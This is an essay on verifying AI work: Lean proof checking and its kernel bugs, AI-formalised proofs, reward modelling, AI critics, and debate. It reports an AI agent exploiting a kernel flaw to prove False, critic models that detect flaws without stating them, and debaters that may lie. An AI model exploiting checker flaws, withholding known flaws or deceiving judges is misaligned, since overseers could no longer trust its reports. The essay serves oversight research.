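The axioms are the easiest to check. Most Lean mathematics uses the same three, and a reader can see at once if an author has added another. This check matters because a user can fill a gap in a proof with a placeholder that makes Lean assume the missing result, and the file will still compile. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites an audit that rejected 19 of 44 compiled AI proofs for using this placeholder.

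A flaw in the kernel is more serious. It can let someone prove the proposition False, from which every other statement follows, as *The Equational Theories Project* (2025) explains. Such a flaw let Lean accept a wrong AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which Ramana Kumar published in July 2026. The conjecture states that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd.

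Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, explains the cause in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026). For one complicated kind of definition, the kernel failed to check some of the arguments, so it could accept an invalid one. Three days after Kumar's post, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the trick to a short proof of False, and the developers had a fix an hour after the report. The main independent kernel, nanoda, had also accepted the false proof because of an unrelated flaw. Its developers had already fixed that flaw, but Kumar's check used a week-old version.

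Lawrence Paulson, who has worked on proof assistants for decades, wrote in Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that got past a kernel. Two days later de Moura reported several. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had used an AI system specialised in cybersecurity to search the kernel for further mistakes, and nanoda caught every one the system found. Because these mistakes came from a deliberate search, they show that a second kernel can help, but not how often it would stop a false proof in ordinary use.

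*Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1* (2026) reports that Lean 4.34.0 fixed three more flaws, and that an OpenAI agent had used one of them to prove False in two ways. The software around the kernel can fail too. In *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, Ilunga (2026) used a fault in a routine that cuts up text to make Lean display a few meaningless lines as a checked proof.

The developers responded by writing kernels that come with proofs of correctness. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes one, con-leche, which Claude wrote under Joachim Breitner's supervision. Its proof shows that con-leche cannot accept a false theorem, assuming that set theory is consistent and the compiler works properly. To guard against compiler faults, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into the programming language Rust, as con-ron. A false proof would now be accepted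 by both kernels only if it exploited faults in two unrelated compilers.

An honest mistake in a proof is very unlikely to trigger a kernel flaw, but a system that searches for flaws may find one and use it repeatedly. The kernel's error rate therefore depends on who writes the proofs. Breitner (2026) reports in *Riemann con leche* that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a flaw in Lean unless someone asked it to.

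### From 20 work-years to 11 days

Until recently, formal proof was a poor example of the cost version, because someone had to write the formal proof before a computer could check it. The Kepler conjecture states that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the one grocers use for oranges. Hales, who proved it, reports that the formal version took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines. Few results justified that much work, and a referee could check a proof by hand with far less.

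In September 2026, Anthropic announced that an internal AI model had formalised a complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had £1 million over five years to formalise part of a more modern proof. In Xena's *FLT* (2026), he wonders whether Anthropic spent more. Anthropic's proof ran to 13.4 million lines, but AI-written proofs can be longer than they need to be. Pruning cut a formal proof about spheres in 24 dimensions from 500,000 lines to 200,000.

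Checking still takes little effort by comparison. Con-leche checks all 2.5 million lines of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight processor threads. But Buzzard's own computer ran out of memory on the Fermat proof, so Anthropic lent him one with 96 processor cores. Compiling the proof there took nearly 20 times as long as compiling Mathlib. De Moura warns that today's independent kernels cannot handle the billion-line libraries that some people now propose. Large proofs therefore need a lot of computing power, but checking them takes little human time.

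Mathematicians learned almost nothing about Fermat's Last Theorem from its formalised proof. Buzzard had already been 99.9 percent sure of the theorem. Formalisation is more useful for results that no person has checked.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The best example is the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about where the zeta function equals zero. This function describes how the prime numbers are spread out. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean and a four-page note. According to *AI is turning math into a science* (Cutts, 2026), Claude had also drafted a prose version, but it ran to 250,000 pages and Alpöge thought it unfit to publish. Cutts estimates that just reading the Lean code would take more than 13 work-years.

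*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) describes how Lean's users and developers certified the proof a day later. Mathlib already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts in Lean and number theory had vetted. Dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same exported file, and two tools confirmed that the theorem's statement in it matched Mathlib's exactly. Several kernels by different authors, including con-leche and con-ron, then checked the exported file. That file contains only data, so any malicious code in the original files could not affect the check.

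This supports the capability version more strongly than anything in the previous section. People who could not have found the proof established that it was right without reading it. The cost version also holds, since the check took a day and the hypothesis had been open since 1859.

Machine checking strengthens the reliability version the most. In the earlier example with one good candidate in 1,000, errors made up 92 percent of what the verifier accepted. With a kernel that wrongly accepted one bad candidate in a million, errors would make up about 0.1 percent, so the generator could fail almost every time without doing harm.

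### The part that people still read

The Riemann hypothesis was a favourable case because a short, vetted statement already existed. In *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, Kallel and El Louadi (2026) examined ten results that OpenAI published with Lean proofs in August 2026. The proofs take up 20.6 megabytes and the files with the statements 55.6 kilobytes. A person who trusts Lean's kernel has to read only the statements, about a quarter of one percent of the material.

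That small part is hard to read. The statements rely on 218 definitions that OpenAI's system wrote instead of taking them from Mathlib. For example, a result about the difficulty of a lattice problem uses its own definitions of a Turing machine and NP. The theorem means what it should only if these definitions are right. According to the repository's record, AI agents did the review, with no human expert.

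The length of a formal statement varies by theorem. *Formalizing Carleson's Theorem in Lean* (2026) reports that a reader needs to check 170 lines beyond Mathlib. A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, needs more than 10,000 lines, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). The company Axiom formalised the classification of finite simple groups, whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all of them carefully.

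One of OpenAI's ten results shows what can happen without an expert reader. It is a counterexample to Alain Connes's conjecture that an algebra built from a certain kind of infinite group determines the group. Within a day, a critic argued that OpenAI's groups lacked a property the conjecture requires. A mathematician at OpenAI rebutted the critique, and others found an apparent error in it and suspected that a machine had written it. Four weeks later the dispute was still unresolved, and some people had decided which side was right by asking language models.

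Kallel and El Louadi report that the formal statement includes the property and defines it in the standard way. If so, the kernel has already checked that the groups have it, since it rejects any proof that applies a lemma to a case the lemma does not cover. An objector would have to find a fault in the kernel or in another definition. Kallel and El Louadi point to the definition of a second property, which may cover too narrow a range of cases. They do not call it an error, but they think a specialist needs to settle it. The specialist must know the relevant algebra, read Lean fluently and be willing to spend days on another organisation's claim.

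Careful people also make mistakes in formal statements. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), experts wrote and reviewed 50 statements by hand. AI audits then found mistakes in 11 of them. The audits also found seven other cases where the published paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one. Formal Conjectures, a Google DeepMind collection, had 3,604 statements and had accepted 511 corrections by October 2026.

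Sometimes the experts have to make a judgement call. *Fyan* (2026) describes an AI audit that marked 51 statements as close to the original but not the same. Human experts accepted 18 of these as faithful and rejected 33.

AI can make Lean statements easier to check. On *Prove2Me* (2026), the platform behind the Fermat proof, an AI agent translates each important statement from Lean back into ordinary mathematical notation. A person who knows the mathematics, but not necessarily Lean, then compares it with the original. The translation can also be wrong. *M2F* (2026) uses AI reviewers only for sorting, because they may share the mistakes of the AI system that wrote the statement. The Annals audit suggests that AI reviewers are good at catching people's mistakes, but that doesn't show they would catch an AI system's mistakes.

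### A theorem that is true and beside the point

Buzzard gives a formal version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false:

```
∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

The symbol ∀ means "for all", and ℕ stands for the natural numbers, which in Lean include 0. Setting a, b and c to 0 and n to 3 gives 0 + 0 = 0, so the statement fails. This mistake is fairly harmless because nobody can prove a false statement with a sound kernel, so anyone who tries will eventually discover the problem.

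Suppose an AI system fixes the mistake by requiring positive numbers, but also changes how n enters the statement:

```
∀ a b c : ℕ, a > 0 → b > 0 → c > 0 →
  ∃ n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 ∧ a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

The symbol ∃ means "there is", so this version claims only that for any three positive numbers there is some exponent from 3 upwards for which the equation fails. Fermat's claim was that it fails for every such exponent. The weaker version has a short proof. If the equation held for both 3 and 4, then c would be larger than a and b, and

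c⁴ = c·c³ = c·a³ + c·b³ > a⁴ + b⁴,

which contradicts the equation for 4. So the equation fails for at least one of the two exponents. Lean would accept a proof of this, with no placeholder and no extra axiom, and a hurried reader could take it for one of the most famous theorems in mathematics.

Similar errors happen in serious work. Kallel and El Louadi cite a criticism that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture lets a constant depend on the arrangement of spheres, although the intended claim has one constant for all arrangements. Lean's conventions can also mislead readers. Division by zero gives an answer in Lean, so a formula may hold in cases that the original theorem was not meant to include. *Prove2Me* shows a faulty statement about numbers that are both greater than n and at most n, although no such numbers exist.

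A checked proof also does not show that the accompanying text is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, asked ChatGPT to translate a faulty proof into Lean. The proof was meant to show that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, but it wrongly factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which gives −1 instead of 1 at x = 0. ChatGPT returned a correct Lean proof with the right factors, so the check succeeded although the written argument was wrong.

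Bastounis and colleagues found a milder mismatch in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations. One estimate in the paper needs four extra derivatives, while its Lean counterpart needs five. The Lean theorem is correct, but people still have to check the paper's argument. About 290 results in OpenAI's October release came with Lean code. For about 38 of them, the code does not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never claimed that it did.

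### DeMillo and Lipton's objections

Richard DeMillo and Richard Lipton doubt that machine checking can replace human readers. In 1979, with Alan Perlis, they argued that people come to trust a theorem by reading it, criticising it and using it, and that nobody will do this with long mechanical proofs about programs. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) apply the argument to OpenAI's October release and raise objections about specification, regress and utility.

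DeMillo and Lipton point out that a computer can correctly prove a statement that was specified wrongly. Their example is Euler's formula, V − E + F = 2, for a solid with V corners, E edges and F flat faces. A cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2, but a picture frame gives 0 and a cube with a hollow inside gives 4. Mathematicians took about a century to define "solid" in a way that excluded such cases. DeMillo and Lipton expect AI systems to make similar mistakes in their definitions, and experts to spend days on the definitions before they can start on the proofs.

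The Fermat example shows that the danger is real, but Euler's argument was on paper, so the example is not evidence that formal proof makes the danger worse. If anything, a proof assistant would have helped, because with a definition of "solid" that allowed picture frames, the formula would have been false and nobody could have proved it. The errors that get through are the ones that make a theorem easier to prove. Buzzard reasons the same way when he writes that the best evidence that Axiom stated the classification correctly is that Axiom proved it. DeMillo and Lipton also predict that formal provers will always report failure on truly interesting theorems, but the proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem and the Riemann hypothesis contradict this.

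Kallel and El Louadi defend a narrower form of the objection, which they take from the philosopher James Fetzer. To check by machine that a formal statement captures an informal question, one would need a formal version of the question, which someone would then have to check. The process can end only in a person's judgement. I think this is right, so the kernel cannot do all the checking, but it leaves the person with a few hundred lines to judge instead of 17 million.

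The regress objection is that every checker needs a checker. DeMillo and Lipton list the things a mathematician must trust, including the language model, the translation into Lean, the kernel and the kernel's compiler. They cite Ken Thompson's 1984 lecture, which showed that a compiler can insert hidden behaviour into programs whose source code looks clean. The language model does not belong on the list, because the kernel checks its output however it was produced, but the rest does. Independent kernels make a shared fault less likely, but even con-leche's proof assumes that set theory is consistent, and the official kernel checked that proof. These dependencies are a good reason to reject the claim on Lean's website that the kernel "guarantees absolute correctness".

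DeMillo and Lipton add that one undetected flaw in a shared library could make everything built on it worthless. That would be a disaster, but a repairable one, because developers can recheck all of Mathlib in minutes after they fix a kernel. Nobody can recheck the journals this way when an old paper turns out to be wrong.

Their utility objection is that even a correct proof is of little use if nobody can read it. Such a proof conveys a single bit of information, verified or not, and a graduate student can learn no technique from it. Other mathematicians share the concern. Cutts quotes Jordan Ellenberg, who said a year before Alpöge's proof that a huge Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis would not count as a proof for him. Benjamin Friedman, in his essay for Proofs and Prompts, believes results that Lean has checked but calls doing so basically an appeal to authority.

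This objection does not count against any of the three versions of the premise, which are about judging whether work is right. A supervisor often just wants a yes or no answer. If an engineer asks whether new payments code can ever charge a customer twice, a trustworthy "no" is valuable even if she cannot follow the proof. The objection matters when people need to understand the work to use it, as mathematicians do, and as researchers would if an AI system gave them a theory of why its successor was safe.

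People also don't have to choose between machine checking and reading. In May 2026 an OpenAI model refuted a conjecture of Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart. The same day, five mathematicians published a short version that people could follow. Lean experts want large-scale formalisation to serve human readers as well. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) supports the idea but warns that a hasty effort would waste resources and probably do lasting damage.

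### Verified software

Programmers can use the same method to prove things about code, which is closer to the work people most often give to AI systems. The best-known example is seL4, the core of an operating system, which took 20 person-years to verify. In October 2026 Anthropic described a much larger effort in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*. Anthropic and its partner Theorem had Claude write machine-checked proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. In some cases Claude first had to repair faults it found in the code.

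Whether this supports the cost version depends on the specification. Wentworth's estimate that writing the specification takes at least as much work as writing the code is clearly wrong for some tasks. A complete specification for a program that sorts a list has two conditions, that the output is in order and that it contains the same items as the input, each the same number of times. These conditions apply to every sorting program, however complicated. They are also easy to get wrong. If the specification omits the second, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it.

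The property proved for many libraries, that a program never crashes with a memory error, is shorter still. Its wording is roughly the same for every program, so it takes almost no work to write for each new library. But it covers almost nothing of what a library is meant to do. The proofs are also limited. For one library for RISC-V chips, they cover only single-threaded test programs built from the library, and only inputs up to a set size.

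Cryptographic code falls between these cases. A mathematical definition of the algorithm usually exists, and many fast, intricate programs can implement it. In *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero (2026) take their specifications from separate libraries and use AI systems to write the proofs. The company Succinct verified its own cryptographic protocol with Claude. It reports in *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* that the work took one to two times as long as writing the paper about it and uncovered a bug. Some of the trusted statements also contained mistakes that weakened the theorems, and the team found most of the mistakes only after building a tool to audit the statements.

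Specifications also have to describe the world around the program. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) reports that AI agents helped to verify xv6, a small operating system, down to the instructions of the processor. Of the 13 bugs the project found, ten were in the core of the system, one was in a program that runs on it, one was in the formal description of the processor, and one was in that description's translation into Lean. The researchers noticed the fault in the description because a proof failed, so a fault that made the proofs easier might have stayed hidden.

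Fetzer described this gap in the 1980s, and better proofs cannot close it. *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1* makes the same point about proofs that an AI system is safe, since they are proofs about a model of the system. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes a project in which no person reads any proof, and the reviewer asks only whether the proof passed the checker and whether the statement is the intended one. Even in that project, the links between the verified design and the chip's circuits rely on other tools, because Lean cannot yet read the files involved.

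For the payments code, the specification might start with "no customer pays twice for the same order". Someone then has to define when two orders are the same and state what the bank's computers may do, such as take the money and fail to confirm it. If this takes longer than writing the 300 lines, as Wentworth expected, the first version takes more work to verify than to write. Later versions take less work to verify, because the engineer can keep the specification when an AI agent rewrites the code. She needs to read only the changes to the specification, and the kernel checks the rest. No one knows how to write a specification for an app whose purpose is to be pleasant to use.

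## What reward modelling and AI-written critiques need

Most people can tell whether they enjoy using an app, even though nobody can write a formal specification for one that is pleasant to use. Reward modelling relies on such judgements to train a reward model, which then scores the agent during training.

### Many judgements at a low price

The reward model saves labour because people have to judge only some of the agent's attempts. OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, on about 300,000 attempts with about 50,000 human comparisons, according to *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*.

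The time each judgement takes still matters a great deal. If a comparison takes five minutes, two people can make 50,000 in about a year. Making that many in a year would take 21 people at 50 minutes each, and 300 people at 12 hours each, the time Leike allows for reviewing a conference paper. The method therefore needs judgements that take little time in absolute terms, which the cost version of the premise does not guarantee.

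The judgements can be noisy. If human labellers pick the better of two answers 70 percent of the time and make their mistakes independently, a majority vote of nine is right 90 percent of the time. A reward model trained on many such labels averages out the noise in a similar way. But more labels do not help if most labellers share a blind spot. Training agents that outperform their judges also requires the capability version of the premise to be true.

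### Helpers for judging the next agent

Leike and colleagues proposed recursive reward modelling for work that people cannot judge unaided, in which each trained agent helps people judge the next one. If an agent writes research papers, the helper might check whether the experiments were sound and whether the paper reports them accurately.

People train each helper by judging its output, so that output has to be easier to judge than the original work. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* gives a case where this may fail. To judge a plan for solving climate change, someone may need answers to hard economic questions, and those may depend on predictions about the effects of climate change, so the smaller questions may be no easier than the original one.

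The scheme also has to cover every aspect of the work that matters. If nobody assesses whether a novel's ending makes sense, the agent may write any ending. Leike and colleagues suggest that one agent could propose a list of aspects to assess and another could look for omissions.

They leave open whether errors accumulate from one level to the next. Suppose the first helper misleads its users 5 percent of the time. If each new level multiplies that rate by 1.2, the rate reaches about 12 percent after five more levels. If each new level corrects some earlier errors and multiplies the rate by 0.8, the rate falls to about 1.6 percent.

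Leike and colleagues compare the scheme to formulas in logic. Plain reward modelling resembles ∃x φ(x), which says that there is some work x that passes a person's check φ. One level of recursion resembles ∃x ∀y φ(x, y), which says that there is some work x that still passes whatever comment y a helper makes about it. Because the person checks only one pair of x and y at a time, the comparison works only if the helper finds the most damaging comment whenever there is one.

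### Yes-or-no answers and missing explanations

Leike and colleagues proposed asking for an explanation when a question has a yes-or-no answer, but this works only if the system can give its reasons. Leike's post gives the example of a program that relies on a large number being prime. If the system cites a statistical test for primes, a person can learn how the test works and accept it as evidence. If the system has no evidence to offer, a helper can point this out, and the user has to discard the program even if the number is prime.

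Leike considers a harder case, in which a system predicts how drugs affect the body but cannot explain its predictions. People could not judge whether a new drug it proposed was safe without human trials, and the trials could miss side effects that take years to appear. Requiring explanations would keep out some bad drugs, but also some good ones.

### Iterated amplification

Paul Christiano and colleagues proposed a related scheme, iterated amplification, in 2018. A person splits a hard question into smaller ones, gives them to copies of the current model and combines the answers. Developers then train the next model to imitate what the person and the copies produced together, and repeat the process with that model. Recursive reward modelling is a form of iterated amplification in the broad sense, but most people use "iterated amplification" for the version with imitation. This version depends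 on tasks splitting into parts that the person and the copies can handle, and on the person being able to tell whether the partial answers add up to a sound whole. Leike points out that it hardly depends on judging being easier than doing.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested a kind of splitting without the training step. It used questions on which OpenAI's GPT-5-mini was least confident. The model split each question into subtasks, answered them, asked a person to answer those it was unsure of, and combined the results. Accuracy was higher than unaided people's by 25 percentage points on questions about long texts, 18 on very hard exam questions and 10 on factual questions. Each gain was measured on 30 questions or fewer.

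Splitting questions into subtasks did not help at all on three sets of questions about detecting deception. Xu and colleagues think this is because the subtasks covered what a conversation was about and not whether the AI system in it was deceiving someone. A person who supervises AI systems needs to be able to tell whether a system is deceiving someone, and that question may not split into parts that reveal the answer.

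### The first test of critiques

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, published by OpenAI in 2022, reported the first direct test of whether a model's critiques help people judge. Labellers read summaries of one aspect of a text, such as the setting of a story, and listed as many flaws as they could. Half of the time, they also saw eight critiques written by the model. One summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique pointed out that the kingdom was in a video game.

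With the critiques, labellers found about 50 percent more flaws in roughly the same time. The critiques also helped with summaries that other people had written to mislead, each with a flaw meant to be hard to spot. Labellers found the planted flaw 45 percent of the time with critiques and 27 percent without. These gains do not appear to come from labellers accepting bad critiques, since the people who wrote the misleading summaries judged 71 percent of the objections valid with critiques and 73 percent without.

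Assisted labellers still missed more than half of the planted flaws, and most of the extra flaws they found were minor. The researchers had first tried to help labellers choose the better of two summaries, the kind of judgement used to train InstructGPT's reward model. Critiques written by people made these choices more accurate, but the gain from the model's critiques was too small to distinguish from noise.

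### Flaws that a model detects but does not state

The same paper asks whether a model's critiques mention all the flaws that it can detect. The researchers compared three measurements of a model:

- The generator score, G, is the average quality of the model's answers.
- The discriminator score, D, is the quality after selection by the model. It writes two answers, estimates how likely each is to contain a flaw, and keeps the better one.
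- The critique score, C, is the quality after selection by critique. The model criticises both answers, a person judges how serious each criticism is, and the answer with the less serious flaw wins.

One way to measure quality is to count how often the selected answer beats the model's first answer, counting a tie as half a win. G is then 50 percent by definition. A perfect selector scores 75 percent, because half of the time the first answer is already the better one and selecting it counts as a tie.

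D and C were usually higher than G, so both the model's estimates and its critiques helped to pick better answers. For summaries, D was also higher than C, because the model correctly rated some answers as worse but did not write critiques that convinced a person. This gap did not shrink in larger models. It also appeared in 3-SAT problems, where a critique has to name a clause that the proposed solution breaks. On addition problems and reading tests, C was higher than D, perhaps because C had the advantage of an exact check on each critique.

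A model may have learned that a certain writing style tends to go with poor summaries without having identified any error, so a gap does not prove that it is withholding a specific objection. Leike wrote later in 2022 that the gap was surprisingly small and that his team had struggled to find a clean example of it elsewhere, although it worried him that the gap did not shrink as models got larger. Even if the gap has a harmless explanation, it can distort training. If people penalise only the flaws that a critic can explain to them, the agent can score well with answers whose flaws the critic cannot explain.

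### Critics for code

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, applied the method to code. They trained CriticGPT, a critic based on GPT-4, mainly on programs written by ChatGPT in which contractors had planted subtle bugs. It caught many more of the planted bugs than other contractors did, even though they had a median of five years' Python experience, could run the code and spent about 50 minutes on each program. McAleese and colleagues attribute the gap partly to the contractors writing shorter reviews and not knowing some of the software libraries.

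The critic also examined ChatGPT training answers that a labeller had rated "flawless", most of which did not involve code. When it raised a problem and a person then reviewed the answer, the problem substantially lowered the rating 24 percent of the time. A second labeller working without critiques gave such answers similarly low ratings only 6 percent of the time.

However, CriticGPT reported imaginary bugs and trivial complaints much more often than people did. The more claims a critique made, the more likely it was to include both a real bug and a false one. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's critiques made fewer false claims than CriticGPT alone, but their critiques were no more complete. GPT-4 is far behind current models, so these error rates are a poor guide to today's critics. The programs were also short, and the study did not cover bugs spread over many lines.

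### Is a critique easier to judge than the work?

The recursive step depends on whether critiques are easier to judge than the work they criticise, and the evidence is mixed. In the study of summaries, labellers agreed about 75 percent of the time on which of two critiques was more helpful, the same rate as for which of two summaries was better. McAleese and colleagues planted bugs partly because they expected contractors to struggle with critiques that made obscure claims. Raters agreed more often when they had a description of the planted bug, which a developer supervising real work would not have. Critics trained without planted bugs did much worse.

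Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, tested the question with 32 graduates. Some answered exam questions. Others read two of these answers and wrote a critique that ended in an answer of their own. A third person read two critiques and the original answers, then gave a final answer. These final answers were more accurate than those of people answering alone and usually took no longer to produce, but each relied on two earlier answers and two critiques. Wen and colleagues therefore also compared them with a majority vote among critiques that took about the same total effort.

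| Exam | Answering alone | Judging two critiques | Vote among critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 49.1% | 60.9% | 60.8% |
| Mathematics | 66.3% | 90.6% | 86.6% |
| Chinese reading | 71.6% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| Figure puzzles | 65.0% | 79.7% | 77.1% |
| Civil service test | 69.7% | 85.9% | 84.9% |

Each exam had 64 questions, so judging critiques beat the vote by fewer than three questions in every case. Most of the improvement came from pooling several people's work, and the results are only weak evidence that critiques of critiques are easier to judge.

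The participants also judged work by a model that was better at the task than they were. On hard mathematics questions, they were right 44 percent of the time alone, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B was right 63 percent of the time. Participants were right 69 percent of the time when they saw two of the model's answers, 70 percent with two of its critiques, and 66 percent with two critiques of critiques. They took 21 to 25 minutes on each question, about as long as they needed to answer it unaided. This supports the capability version, since participants judging the model's work did better than either did alone, but not the cost version. When AI systems replaced people as judges of the critiques, they had notable difficulty with the higher levels of critique.

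### When help misleads

Other studies gave people an AI system's verdict or suggested answers instead of critiques, and this often made them repeat the system's mistakes. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people check the accuracy of sentences written by Google's model Gemini. An AI assistant searched the web, quoted evidence, reasoned about it and gave a verdict. When the assistant had low confidence, showing people its verdict and reasoning raised their accuracy if the verdict was right and lowered it if the verdict was wrong.

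Showing raters only the search results and the quoted evidence worked better. When the assistant's hidden verdict was right, their accuracy rose from 71 to 79 percent. When it was wrong, their accuracy was 64 percent, compared with 62 percent without help. A quotation from a web page is easier to check than an argument about what it means, so this form of help comes closest to what recursive reward modelling needs. After the raters had gained practice, however, evidence no longer improved their accuracy, and the assistant's full output, including its verdict and confidence, lowered it.

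Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions, such as whether an AI agent's plan was safe or whether a model was lying. In one condition, people saw up to three possible answers from Anthropic's model Sonnet, each with a short rationale. Committees of three were right about as often with this help (61.7 percent) as without it (62.5 percent). But on questions that Sonnet got wrong, the help lowered their accuracy from 36.7 to 20.6 percent. Sonnet was wrong on about 347 of every 1,000 questions, and the committees were right on about 71 of those with help, compared with 127 without it.

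People often failed to recognise the right answer when it was listed. On questions about lying, when the model's first choice was wrong but another listed answer was right, only 11 percent of those who chose from the list picked the right one. Splitting questions into subtasks had a similar effect in a test with Gemini, where accuracy on Gemini's errors fell from 36.2 to 21.8 percent. Shi and colleagues did not assign people to the conditions at random, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the drop.

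A reward model trained on these assisted judgements would look about as accurate overall as one trained on unassisted judgements, but it would correct fewer of the model's errors. The 2022 study had less of this problem, perhaps because a critique draws attention to a possible flaw, whereas a suggested answer gives the person something to agree with.

### Verifying a bug and finding none

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* justifies critiques by claiming that "verifying a bug in code is easier than finding bugs". The experiments mostly support this for specific flaws. Labellers who saw the model's critiques confirmed many flaws they would otherwise have missed, without accepting a noticeably larger share of invalid ones. Whether verification is easier is less clear for obscure complaints, on which raters disagreed, and for assertions that nobody can test by running the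 code.

The slogan does not cover the case where the critic and the person find nothing, which matters for the dispute about whether critics can ever establish that code is sound. Suppose half of all summaries contain a flaw as well hidden as those in the 2022 study, and labellers never object to a sound summary. If an unaided labeller finds no flaw, there is still a 42 percent chance that one exists. With the model's critiques, the chance is 35 percent. The critiques help the labeller find flaws much more often, but when she finds none, the summary is only slightly more likely to be sound than if she had worked unaided.

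Training can tolerate some missed flaws. If labellers catch 45 percent of flawed answers and rarely object to sound ones, sound answers will score better on average, and the agent will learn to produce more of them. But if the missed flaws have something in common, the agent will learn to produce flaws of that kind. Catching 45 percent of flaws would not be enough for a person who has to approve a single piece of work, such as the code for a payment system.

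## What debate and interactive proofs need

A critic can be wrong too, and a person reading its objection may have no way to tell. Debate lets the other side reply. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training two equally capable AI systems to argue against each other in front of a weaker human judge. Each system answers the question, they take turns making short statements, and the judge decides which gave the most useful true information. The debate is zero-sum, so each system does better by exposing the other's mistakes.

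In one of their examples, the debate is about where to go on vacation. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge hears no arguments about the beaches or the weather. If both debaters are strong, each has picked its best line of argument, so an answer that survives this exchange would probably have survived other lines of argument too.

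### One disputed number

Suppose Alice is asked how many primes there are from 1 to 16. The right answer is six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but she says seven. Under a scheme that Irving and colleagues describe, she has to split the range in half and give a count for each half. Bob picks the half whose count he thinks is wrong, and Alice splits that half in the same way.

| Disputed range | Alice's count | Her counts for the two halves | Half that Bob disputes |
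|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 7 | 1–8: 4, 9–16: 3 | 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 3 | 9–12: 1, 13–16: 2 | 13–16 |
| 13–16 | 2 | 13–14: 1, 15–16: 1 | 15–16 |
| 15–16 | 1 | 15: 1, 16: 0 | 15 |

The judge now only has to decide whether 15 is prime. It is 3 × 5, so Alice loses. The judge has done four additions, to check that Alice's halves add up, and one primality test. For the numbers up to 2^300, where nobody could count the primes directly, the debate would take 300 rounds and still end with a single test. If Alice had told the truth, every half Bob could dispute would have been right, and he would have lost at the last step.

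Irving and colleagues use this kind of argument to compare debate with complexity classes. A judge who sees only an answer and its certificate can settle problems in NP. If an opponent may object, the judge can also settle claims about all cases, such as that a program has no security hole, because a strong opponent would name the hole if there were one. Each further reply extends the range of problems. When the number of turns may grow polynomially with the size of the question, debate reaches PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. For every problem in PSPACE, some polynomial-time judge reaches the right answer if both sides play optimally. Irving and colleagues call this an analogy and don't expect trained systems to solve everything in PSPACE.

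### What has to be true of the judge and the debaters

Debate works only if the judge can settle the final step, one debater argues for the truth, and refuting a lie is no harder than telling it. It therefore relies on an assisted form of the capability version of the premise. A judge who could not check the answer alone can settle the one small point that two stronger systems still dispute.

The final step has to rest on something the debaters cannot fake. Irving and colleagues note that a debate about a coin toss is useless if the judge never sees the coin. In their experiment, the judge was a program that recognised handwritten digits from a few pixels, and the debaters could reveal real pixels but not invent them. The judge was right 59.4 percent of the time when six pixels were chosen at random, and 88.9 percent of the time when two debaters chose the six.

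It is harder to guarantee that at least one debater is truthful. If both systems give the same wrong answer, the judge hears no objection. This could easily happen with two copies of one model, since they share their blind spots.

Irving and colleagues' central claim is that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and they say that only experiments can show where it holds. They also assume that judging a debate is easier than taking part in one. People lack the time to judge every training debate, so a reward model would judge most of them. If the assumption holds, the reward model can be weaker than the debaters.

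### When honesty takes more work

The PSPACE result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. To debate honestly about how many primes there are up to 2^300, Alice needs the true count, which no existing computer could find, but a liar can make up a number. If honest debate takes much more computation than lying, training will produce debaters that lie.

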